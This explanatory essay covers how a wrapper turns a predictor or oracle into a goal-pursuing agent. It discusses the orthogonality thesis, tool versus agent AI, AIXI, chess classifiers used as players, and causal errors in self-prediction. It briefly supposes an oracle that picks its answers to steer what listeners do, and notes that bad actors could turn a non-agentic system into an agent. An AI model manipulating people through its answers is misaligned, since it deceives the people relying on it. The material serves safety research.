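# Turning a predictor or oracle into an agent for any objective

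## Predictors, oracles, tools and agents

A computer system that only predicts what will happen, or only answers questions, can be the main component of a system that pursues a goal. A programmer can write a loop that queries it for the result of each available action, scores those results against a chosen objective, carries out the action with the best score, and repeats.

The inner system is a predictor or an oracle, the program around it is a *wrapper* (engineers who work with language models say "scaffold"), and the combination is an agent. Two arguments about advanced AI use this construction. The first is that AI systems meant only to advise people tend to end up as agents, partly because the conversion takes little work. The second supports the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If a very capable predictor can exist, and the wrapper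 accepts any objective, then a very capable agent with that objective can apparently exist too. The strength of both arguments depends on how well the construction works once its details are filled in.

### The basic terms

A *predictor* gives probabilities for what someone will observe next or for whether a statement is true. A weather model, for example, uses pressure and temperature readings to give a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. The figure is the same for a farmer who needs rain and a couple getting married outdoors.

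A *world model* predicts how a situation will change if a given action is taken. For example, the part of a route planner that estimates arrival times for the bridge and the tunnel is a small world model. An ordinary weather model, by contrast, has no input for what people do. Usage varies, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a component that generates theories to explain data.

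*Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) defines an *oracle* as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A telephone tax helpline is the everyday equivalent. The questions can be much harder than "what happens next?". For example, a caller may ask which of two ways of selling a house costs less in tax, which requires comparing options as well as forecasting. Writers on the subject usually mean a superintelligent oracle, as in LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*, which credits the name to Bostrom. However, an oracle doesn't have to be superintelligent.

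The term *tool AI* comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) says that a tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, then summarises the calculation for a person to consider, while an agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

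Karnofsky also writes that Google Maps has no single parameter it is trying to maximise, although its first step is to maximise one. The two statements are consistent because the maximising happens only inside a calculation. The planner finds the route with the lowest estimated time, but nothing in the software chooses the wording or colours of the display to get the driver onto that route. A tool of this kind still contains more than a predictor, which would only estimate arrival times, because it also has a way of scoring routes and a procedure for comparing them.

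An *agent* chooses actions for the outcomes they will probably bring about. A self-driving car has much the same map as the route planner, but it also controls the steering. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how much a system can do (its "affordances"), how goal-directed it is and how intelligent it is. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) offers what he calls a somewhat informal test of whether a system has goals at all. Under this test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. The self-driving car passes because it arrives at the same address from any street in town. A marble in a bowl also passes, because it rolls to the bottom wherever one drops it, so the test must also require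 that something in the system selects among actions.

An *objective* is a rule that scores outcomes. In a route planner, the driver sets the objective by choosing the fastest route, the shortest one or the one without tolls. Changing that choice doesn't change the map or the traffic estimates. Turning a predictor or oracle into an agent for any objective depends on this separation between objective and predictions.

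A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. A driver who always brakes at amber if there is room to stop is following part of a policy. A self-driving car's policy turns everything its cameras have recorded so far into steering and braking. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a policy can rest on explicit planning, as in a chess program that searches a tree of moves, or on learned behaviour, as in a neural network that proposes a move immediately. A system can therefore have an excellent policy without any component where an engineer could find its objective written down.

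### No preferences, no actions, no answers until asked

People who call a system "just a predictor" tend to mean that it has no preferences, takes no actions, and sits idle until someone asks it something. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A lawn sprinkler on a timer acts on the world without being asked, even though it has no preferences.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome as a mind that takes no actions. Such a person may be very intelligent but cannot affect anything. The example assumes total paralysis, since many real patients can communicate by moving their eyes. The person still has preferences and keeps thinking whether or not anyone asks a question.

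A stockbroker on commission does nothing until the client calls, but the broker would like the client to trade a lot, and it is the broker who places the orders.

An oracle, by definition, acts only by answering questions, but it may or may not have preferences. One of Karnofsky's complaints was that the discussions he had read pictured an oracle as an AI with its own utility function, which people had shut in a box and hoped to control. An oracle like that resembles the broker, because it could choose answers for their effect on what the listener does next. Karnofsky chose the name "tool" for a system without any such motive.

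A predictor is *goal-neutral* if its answers do not depend on which outcomes anyone, including the predictor, would prefer. LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build one. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, starts from the principle that understanding can be separated from preference about how the world unfolds. It proposes making a system as intelligent as possible while limiting its goal-directedness and the actions available to it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, which developers train to please users and which, according to LawZero, pick up unintended goals as a result.

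Neutrality in this sense is a property of the predictor alone. Once a neutral predictor is put inside a wrapper, the combined system has an objective, takes actions, and queries itself continuously, even if the predictor has not changed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) offers guarantees against agency that arises within the predictor, but acknowledges that they do not prevent anyone from using it as part of an agentic system.

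### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi forever.

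Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which he separates from rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept great suffering on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational, because the man could still be superb at getting what he wants, and the thesis requires only that. A predictor is relevant to the thesis because prediction is a large part of what Bostrom means by intelligence. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes seeing what is worth wanting will reject his definition before reaching the construction.

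Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

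Armstrong begins his defence of the thesis by conceding that it is false if taken literally. He excludes some goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, or to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. (A Gödel statement is true of a formal system but cannot be proved within it, so this goal moves out of reach each time the agent improves.) He also excludes goals too complex to use. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if the description of its goal takes up five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is.

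Armstrong narrows the thesis to the claim that "[h]igh-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He drops the idea that intelligence and goals "freely vary" because he finds it hard to say what free variation would mean for an agent that changes over time. He also leaves out lower levels of intelligence, because one can always make an agent stupider.

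"Can exist" is ambiguous. It may mean that such an agent is possible in theory, or that people could build it if they could build an AI at all. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the existence claim in the second sense, and argues instead for the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals extremely little. Neither claim is a forecast, since real developers will use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals. Armstrong thinks the lesson for them is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not give an AI good goals.

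### How the discussion developed

Most of this vocabulary was settled within a few months in 2012. The journal *Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's paper in May and his paper on oracles with Armstrong and Sandberg in June. Karnofsky had already discussed tools and agents in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In 2012 he made the distinction one of his main objections to the institute's work, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, replied that planning tools have hidden difficulties of their own. Armstrong's 2013 paper used the construction in its argument that anyone who could build an oracle could attach it to a less capable agent and get a superintelligent one with the same goal. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools commercially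 and in intelligence. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI", but warned that bad actors could turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding back the results of each action. Bengio's 2026 paper on the predictor is part of the same line of work.

### A greenhouse

Suppose a grower keeps tomato seedlings in a greenhouse with a heater that is either on or off and a roof vent that is either open or shut. A predictor takes the inside temperature, the weather forecast, and the heater and vent settings, and returns the probability that the seedlings survive the next twelve hours. The figures below are illustrative and, for now, assumed to be correct.

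| Heater | Vent | Survival, frosty night | Survival, hot afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Shut | 96% | 30% |
| On | Open | 70% | 55% |
| Off | Shut | 40% | 75% |
| Off | Open | 5% | 98% |

So far this is a world model. It gives a number for each combination but doesn't rate 96 as better than 5. If a program sorts the combinations by that number, highest first, and shows them to the grower, who then turns the switch, the greenhouse has a tool. If the program operates the switch and vent itself, and rechecks the thermometer and forecast every ten minutes, the greenhouse has an agent. Its policy is to heat and shut the vent when frost is coming and do the reverse in hot weather, which keeps the seedlings alive from a wide range of starting temperatures.

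Suppose whitefly get into the greenhouse, and the grower would rather lose the whole crop to frost than spray it. The wrapper only has to pick the lowest figure instead of the highest. On a frosty night it turns the heater off and opens the vent, and the seedlings have a 5 per cent chance of surviving until morning. Nobody has retrained the predictor or altered a number in the table, and the system is now about as good at killing the crop as it was at saving it. It would be much less useful to a grower who cared mostly about the gas bill, because a probability of survival contains no information about how much fuel the heater burns.

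## How a wrapper chooses actions by questioning a predictor

Suppose the greenhouse predictor forecasts energy use as well as survival. The wrapper can then also serve the grower who cares about the gas bill, and it goes round the same loop whatever the objective is:

1. List the actions available now.
2. For each action, query the predictor for the probabilities of the possible outcomes if the wrapper takes it.
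3. Score every outcome under the objective.
4. Average the scores for each action, weighting each outcome by its probability, and take the action with the highest average.
5. Record the action and whatever the sensors report afterwards.
6. Start again with the longer record.

The first four steps fit into one formula:

```
a* = argmax_a  Σ_o  P(o | history, do(a)) · U(o)
```

Here a is a candidate action, and o is a possible outcome, described in enough detail to score it against the objective. The history is everything the system has done and observed so far. P(o | history, do(a)) is the predictor's probability for outcome o, given the history, if the wrapper sets the action to a from outside. The "do" distinguishes setting something from observing it. For example, seeing smoke changes the probability of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

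U(o) is the numerical score that the objective gives to outcome o, and whoever sets up the wrapper has to provide it. Σ_o adds up probability times score over all the outcomes, which gives the action's expected score. argmax_a returns the action with the largest expected score, and `a*` is that action.

The predictor appears in the formula only as P and the objective only as U, so an engineer can replace either one without changing the other. Levine defines an agent in nearly the same way, except that his version compares whole policies and scores complete courses of events. He points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal.

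### The same predictions under four objectives

It is dusk at the greenhouse, and the probability of frost is 0.4. Frost kills any unheated crop. The wrapper can run the heater all night, open the vent and run its fan, or do nothing. Opening the vent lets in enough cold air to kill the crop on half of the frost-free nights too, so the crop's probability of survival with the vent open is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The figures are again invented. The last four columns show each action's expected score under four objectives.

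| Action | Survival | Energy | Save the crop | Use least energy | Lose the crop | Crop value less energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.00 | 30 kWh | **1.00** | −30 | 0 | **70** |
| Vent | 0.30 | 2 kWh | 0.30 | −2 | **0.70** | 28 |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0 kWh | 0.60 | **0** | 0.40 | 60 |

A wrapper that maximises survival chooses heating, one that minimises energy does nothing, and one that minimises survival opens the vent. All three use the same survival and energy columns.

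The last column combines crop survival and energy cost, with a live crop worth 100 and each kilowatt-hour costing 1. The vent has a 0.30 probability of a live crop, which scores 98 after an energy bill of 2, and a 0.70 probability of a dead crop, which scores −2. Its expected score is 0.30 × 98 + 0.70 × (−2) = 28. Heating scores highest, at 70. If the price rises above about 1.33 per kilowatt-hour, heating scores less than 60 and the wrapper leaves the heater off, and the predictor doesn't need the new price as an input.

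The table contains no opinions about what ought to happen to tomatoes. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article, makes this point with an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. The agent needs to know how many paperclips would result from following a given policy, and which policy would produce a large number. Both are questions of fact, so Arbital describes the agent as "constructed entirely out of is-questions". A person who thinks paperclips are worthless could answer them just as well if paid enough to try.

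### What the wrapper gains by looking again

The table assumes that the wrapper decides at dusk and sticks to its decision. Under the mixed objective, the best it can do is 70, which it gets by heating every night, even though most nights have no frost.

Suppose instead that the wrapper waits until the thermometer shows whether frost is forming, and that the heater works fast enough to save the crop at that point. It heats on frosty nights, scoring 70, and does nothing on other nights, scoring 100. The expected score is now 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 100 = 88. The gain of 18 comes from avoiding the heating bill of 30 on six nights out of ten.

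A free look can't lower the expected score, since the wrapper could always ignore the reading. It helps only if the reading could change the decision. The thermometer would be useless if heating cost nothing, because the wrapper would always heat, or if heating cost more than the crop is worth, because it would never heat. The look is worth most, 24, when heating costs 40, the price at which a wrapper deciding at dusk would be indifferent between heating and doing nothing.

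An imperfect reading is still useful. Suppose the thermometer gives the right answer four times out of five, on frosty and frost-free nights alike. After a warning, the probability of frost rises from 0.40 to 0.73, and the wrapper heats. After an all-clear, it falls to 0.14, and the wrapper does nothing. The expected score is 78.8, so this thermometer is worth about half as much as the perfect one. In the formula, the reading is added to the history, which changes the probabilities but not the objective or the list of actions.

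So far the reading has arrived by itself. It is harder for the wrapper to go and get one. Suppose the information comes from a forecasting service that is always right and charges 5. If the wrapper scores buying a forecast as an action on its own, the purchase looks like a waste, because a forecast keeps no seedlings warm. Buying it and then doing nothing scores 55. To see why the purchase is a good idea (88 − 5 = 83, against 70 for heating at once), the wrapper has to work out what it would do after each possible answer. With two steps the calculation becomes:

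```
max_a1  Σ_o1  P(o1 | history, do(a1)) · max_a2  Σ_o2  P(o2 | history, a1, o1, do(a2)) · U(o1, o2)
```

The inner half finds the best second action a2 for each observation o1 that might follow the first action a1. The outer half picks the first action, assuming the wrapper will then take the best second one. The predictor must now give probabilities for what the wrapper observes along the way as well as for the final outcome.

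Looking ahead also changes decisions that have nothing to do with gathering information. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives 1 point each time. The risky one gives 2, but each use has an even chance of ending the interaction before the points arrive. A wrapper that looks only one round ahead values the two actions equally, because an even chance of 2 points is worth 1 point. But if the first round has a weight of one half and each later round has half the weight of the one before, always taking the safe action is worth 1 in total, while always taking the risky one is worth only two thirds.

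Looking ahead takes a lot of calculation. A greenhouse wrapper that chooses among three actions every ten minutes for twelve hours makes 72 choices, which gives more than 10³⁴ possible sequences of actions, even before counting the different readings the thermometer might show. Practical systems therefore examine only a small fraction of the possibilities, or have another component propose good plans directly.

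### AIXI

The limiting case of the loop is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it in detail. AIXI's predictor starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights after each observation. Its planner evaluates every possible course of action up to a horizon and chooses the one with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI because the ideal predictor is incomputable.

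Hutter treats prediction as the difficult half. An agent with a finite lifetime in a completely known, deterministic environment can find the best policy by going through all possible behaviours in advance. He says this is unremarkable, because assuming a known environment "has trivialized everything". AIXI replaces the known environment with a universal predictor, so it is a clear example of the construction, although its objective is more restricted than U in the formula. It receives rewards as part of its observations and maximises their sum. Arbital notes that the objective of AIXI-tl, a version with limits on time and program length, can only be a function of its sensory data, so it would be hard to adapt to an objective such as making large diamonds.

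Wyeth and Hutter loosen this restriction by letting the agent maximise any continuous function of its history of actions and observations. "Continuous" here means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the score. They prove that an optimal policy exists. But a diamond can still affect the score only through what the agent observes.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a more practical version of the idea in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They regard training a very large model to predict internet data as a rough approximation of the universal predictor. The AIXI "recipe" would then be to add explicit planning and decision-making scaffolding to the model. They leave open how closely current agent scaffolding fits that ideal.

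### What the wrapper adds

The predictor supplies P. Everything else in the loop comes from the wrapper:

- an objective;
- a set of candidate actions;
- a rule for choosing among them;
- a memory that holds the history;
- a channel to the world, which carries actions out and observations back.

The result depends heavily on which candidate actions the wrapper lists. Covering the seedlings with fleece might give a survival probability of 0.95 and use no energy, and the predictor might return those figures if queried. But a wrapper that lists only heating, venting and doing nothing will never query the predictor about fleece, so it will keep using 30 kWh a night.

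The wrapper's action also depends on its choice rule, and picking the highest expected score is only one option. A grower could have the wrapper take the cheapest action that keeps the probability of survival above 0.5, in which case it would do nothing. With the same probabilities, a more cautious grower could have it take the action whose worst outcome is least bad for the crop, and it would heat.

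The channel can also be a person. If the grower always, without thinking, turns whichever switch the screen recommends, the program and the grower together run the same loop as the automatic greenhouse.

The list fits Bengio and colleagues' account of agency fairly well. The predictor supplies most of the intelligence, the candidate actions and the channel are the affordances, and the objective and the choice rule provide the direction. Memory has no obvious place in their scheme, but its absence can be the most noticeable fault in practice.

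### A classifier of chess moves

In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess-playing AI with a classifier that only learns to assign high probability to the data. They call the chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and say the classifier is not goal-directed. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that he could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. He argued that the only difference between this AI and a chess-playing one would be whether someone calls its outputs "classifications" or "moves".

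Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already built almost exactly this system, which they describe in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins and trained neural networks to predict, from a position and a move, which bin Stockfish's estimate would fall into. This is ordinary classification, and the networks never played a game during training.

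To turn the network into a player, Ruoss and colleagues run it on every legal move, average the bins' win percentages weighted by their probabilities, and play the move with the highest average. This is the formula from the beginning of the section, with bins as outcomes and win percentages as scores. On Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit used to label the data, reached 2713. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a different chess model, later tested three of the project's networks against Stockfish and rated them between about 2400 and 2580 on its own scale.

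Relabelling is therefore almost enough. The candidate actions are the legal moves, which a few lines of code can generate from the rules. The choice rule is to take the move with the highest number, except in the first five moves of a Lichess game, when the program adds a little randomness so that opponents can't beat it by repeating an old game. The channel is a connection to Lichess.

The relabelled classifier receives the current position and almost none of the moves that led to it, so it cannot tell whether a position has occurred before. This matters because a chess game is drawn if the same position comes up three times. Ruoss and colleagues added code that checks whether a move would make a position occur for the third time and, if so, resets the move's value to 50 per cent. The code checks only the next move, so it cannot prevent the player from being forced into a repetition later.

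The other problem appears in games that the program has practically won. Stockfish's labels give 100 per cent to every forced checkmate, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five look equally good. The program keeps no record of its plan from the previous move, so it may switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. To prevent this, the program plays Stockfish's choice when the best five moves all score above 99 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this switching may partly explain the program's lower rating against other programs, since people tend to resign lost positions and programs play on. They add that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

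How much the wrapper has to do can vary even within one project. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to value positions rather than moves. Its wrapper has to work out the position after each legal move and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off, so the wrapper contains the world model. Another network predicts which move Stockfish would choose, and its wrapper plays the most probable one. This combination plays to win because Stockfish does, even though the wrapper's code never refers to winning.

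In other cases, the wrapper can account for much of the agent's playing strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network rated 1,658 when it plays without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The program around the network adds those 1,593 points, although it relies on the network throughout, and the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 of them.

So the reader's objection is partly right: nobody could tell from the classifier's file alone whether it belongs to an agent. A chess website could use the file to annotate finished games, and a wrapper could use the same file, unchanged, to choose moves on Lichess.

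A classifier can be less of an agent than something else whose outputs people also act on. To tell them apart, we can change what happens to the answers and see whether the answers change. If an engineer reverses the chess wrapper so that it plays the lowest-scoring move, the program starts to lose, but the network returns the same numbers as before because they depend only on the position and the move. If the stockbroker on commission found out that his client always did the opposite of what he recommended, he would soon recommend the opposite of what he wanted the client to do, because his advice depends on how the client will use it.

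The chess example makes the conversion look easier than it usually is. The data define a good move as one that makes winning likely, so the wrapper has hardly anything left to specify. The classifier works for a player that tries to win or, with the rule reversed, for one that tries to lose. It is unreliable for a player that wants a draw, since a value near 50 per cent may mean a certain draw or a position that either side could win. It can't help a player that wants to keep both queens on the board for forty moves. For that, the wrapper would need a predictor that gives the probable positions after each move, including the opponent's replies. The wrapper could then count the queens itself.

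## Predicting the effects of the system's own actions and answers

Unlike the chess classifier's training data, most records cover only the actions people chose, and people tend to have reasons for their choices. A predictor can fit such records perfectly and still lead a wrapper to pick bad actions.

### The heater log

Suppose a second grower works her heater by hand for 200 nights, with a fresh tray of seedlings each night. She listens to the frost forecast before deciding, but she writes down only whether the heater was on and what share of the seedlings survived. Her log leaves out the weather, which splits the nights like this:

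| | Frosty nights | Mild nights | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated | 90 nights, 80% survive | 10 nights, 98% survive | 81.8% survive |
| Unheated | 10 nights, 10% survive | 90 nights, 98% survive | 89.2% survive |

A predictor that learns from the log alone predicts 81.8 per cent survival on heated nights and 89.2 per cent on unheated ones. Both figures are correct for estimating how the seedlings did on a past night, given the heater setting. But a wrapper that uses them to choose the heater setting will leave the heater off every night, and 54 per cent of its seedlings will survive, compared with 89 per cent if it heated every night.

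The grower heated mostly when she expected frost, so a heated night in the log was probably a frosty one. When the wrapper turns the heater on, the weather stays as it was. That is the difference between observing an action and intervening:

```
P(survive | heated)    =  0.9 × 0.80  +  0.1 × 0.98  =  0.818
P(survive | do(heat))  =  0.5 × 0.80  +  0.5 × 0.98  =  0.890
```

Both lines use the same survival rates. The first weights them by how common frost was on the nights she heated, and the second by how common frost is in general. For leaving the heater off, the same change in weighting lowers the figure from 89.2 per cent to 54 per cent. A longer log wouldn't help, because a million nights of the same kind would give the same averages.

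The second line requires a record of the weather and the knowledge that frost influenced the grower but her heater does not influence frost. If she had logged the temperature inside the greenhouse instead, comparing nights with the same inside temperature would hide most of the heater's benefit, because the heater works by warming the air. Alternatively, she could flip a coin to decide when to heat. Heated and unheated nights would then have about the same mix of weather, and the simple averages would be the ones the wrapper needs.

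Even if a log records the weather, a model trained on it may not learn what the heater does if nobody ever varied the heater's setting. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a model can predict past records perfectly without using the action, for example by storing what followed each recorded situation in a table. Such a model gives the same forecast whether the heater is on or off. The paper recommends favouring compact models and, ideally, including some random actions in the records.

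A wrapper that adds its own nights to the log may correct its mistake. With the heater always off, the average for unheated nights drops below 81.8 per cent after about 27 nights, and the wrapper switches to heating. By then it has lost about nine trays' worth of seedlings that heating would have saved. But if 70 per cent of unheated seedlings survive a frost instead of 10, the logged average for unheated nights starts at 95.2 per cent and falls towards the true value of 84 as the wrapper adds its own nights. The average never drops below 81.8, so the wrapper leaves the heater off for good and never records the 89 per cent survival that heating would give.

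### Actions mistaken for evidence

The same error affects sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items so far. A model trained on records of an expert at work can imitate the expert by taking whichever action it predicts next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can go wrong even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

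Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not how the expert knew. After watching the expert open box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random and adds that choice to the history. From this history it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. They call this mistake a self-delusion.

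Their repair is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact (here, the position of the prize), the two ways of updating on an action a and an observation o are:

```
Action as evidence:      P(θ | a, o)      ∝  P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
Action as intervention:  P(θ | do(a), o)  ∝  P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)
```

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The calculation should include this factor when the expert acts but must omit it when the model acts. It includes the observation in both cases, so the model learns from the results of its own actions.

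Ortega and colleagues also tried both rules on five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert the model imitates picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model plays machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any other machine, should fall to a third, because a loss is three times as likely if it is not the best. But the expert would play machine 3 six times as often if it were the best, so a model that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by six. For that model, each loss on machine 3 therefore doubles the odds that it is the best.

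In two of three runs under this rule, the model settled on a wrong machine. In one of them it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. With the repair, the model ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the model kept playing machine 3 despite its losses.

Training a model to make this repair is harder than specifying it. In the method that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what he would have done in the same position, so an expert must be available during training. If there are only old recordings, the model will at some point choose differently from the expert, and the rest of the recording won't show what follows from the model's choice. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's choice doesn't work, because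 the hidden fact may have been different then. They leave this problem open. They also expect the delusion to matter little where observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) retrained a model on the results of its own actions instead. The model had to open a padlock with 15 switches, and it had learned from experts who knew the code. Ten of the settings were the same in every game and five changed. Because the experts never needed a second try, the model predicted that its own guesses at the last five would work. Retraining cut the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, since it still had no information about the last five settings. Learning from the experts did help, as a model trained on random play alone reached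 only 0.05 per cent.

Removing P(a | θ) assumes that the model's choice is unconnected to the hidden fact. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study cases where the two are connected. For example, two copies of one AI play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under causal decision theory, an agent treats its choice as an independent intervention, so it defects, and so does its copy. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news, which here is cooperating, because the copy will do the same. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential choice for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Hutter had said he couldn't rule out treating AIXI's actions this way.

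The heater log doesn't settle the dispute. The grower's heating was evidence of frost because she had heard the forecast. The wrapper doesn't have the forecast, so a careful evidential reasoner would also conclude that the wrapper's heating is not evidence about the weather, and would turn the heater on. The two theories recommend different actions only if the connection remains when the wrapper chooses, as it does with a copy.

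### What the wrapper will do next

Even when the current action is set from outside, the predictor has to predict the system's later behaviour to score that action. The predictor is part of that system, and the later behaviour depends on the predictor's later answers.

Douglas and colleagues use a card game to illustrate the problem. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose the predictor has learned from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who open with a diamond play two more, so the predictor gives that opening a 1/4 chance of winning, against 1/2 for a heart. The wrapper therefore opens with a heart. Yet if it had opened with a diamond, it would have played two more, because a diamond scores better than a heart at each later step.

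Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*. Using do(a) for the first card changes nothing, since a random player's opening is no evidence of anything. The wrapper is too cautious because the forecast assumes that somebody less competent will play the remaining cards, and it will avoid any plan that takes several good moves in a row. There are several other assumptions it could make:

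| Assumed later moves | Score for opening with a diamond | The score is right if |
|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 1/4 | the wrapper plays no better than past players |
| The best available | 1 | the wrapper will be able to find and make those moves |
| A policy set in advance (three diamonds) | 1 | the wrapper keeps to the policy |
| A forecast of the wrapper's own play | between 1/4 and 1 | the forecast is accurate |

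AIXI and the two-step formula for buying a forecast both assume that later moves will be the best available. Besides requiring a lot of calculation, this assumption can be too optimistic. For example, if a random player takes over after the first card, opening with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, and the heart is the better choice.

Setting the whole policy in advance removes the circularity, because the query specifies what the system will do later. But the wrapper then has to compare whole policies, which far outnumber actions.

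The last option avoids most of the search. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, keeps a weighted collection of policies it might be following. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), it adjusts the weights based on how well each policy predicted the agent's actions. It then uses the weighted policies to forecast its later behaviour and picks the action with the highest value under that forecast.

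An agent's forecast of its own actions can keep it from finding out that the forecast is wrong, though. A card player that starts by expecting random play from itself will open with a heart every time, so it never learns that it would have finished the diamonds if it had started them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also found a gap in the original theory, which relies on the agent's real policy being in the collection but doesn't construct any collection for which this holds. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes making the agent take occasional random actions, and argues that this allows a proof of nearly optimal behaviour in the long run without such assumptions. In the card game, an occasional random diamond would show the player what it does next.

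Retraining can have the same effect. In another version of the card game, the model chooses each card as often as winning players did, and Douglas and colleagues then retrain it on its own winning games. The share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 over successive rounds. They prove that this process approaches the best policy in finite games that end in a win or a loss, provided the model initially gives every move some chance. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

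### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the cases described so far, only the wrapper reads the predictor's answers, so they affect the world only through the system's resulting actions. If people also read a forecast, their reactions to it affect the world too.

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 30 per cent, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the figure is 30 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 99 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent would therefore each be correct once published. The bank's accounts are the same in both cases, so knowing more about them would not help the oracle choose between the two figures.

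In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they are about. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may therefore charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a forecast *performatively stable* if no other forecast would have a lower expected error on the outcomes it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected error when each candidate is judged on the outcomes that candidate would bring about.

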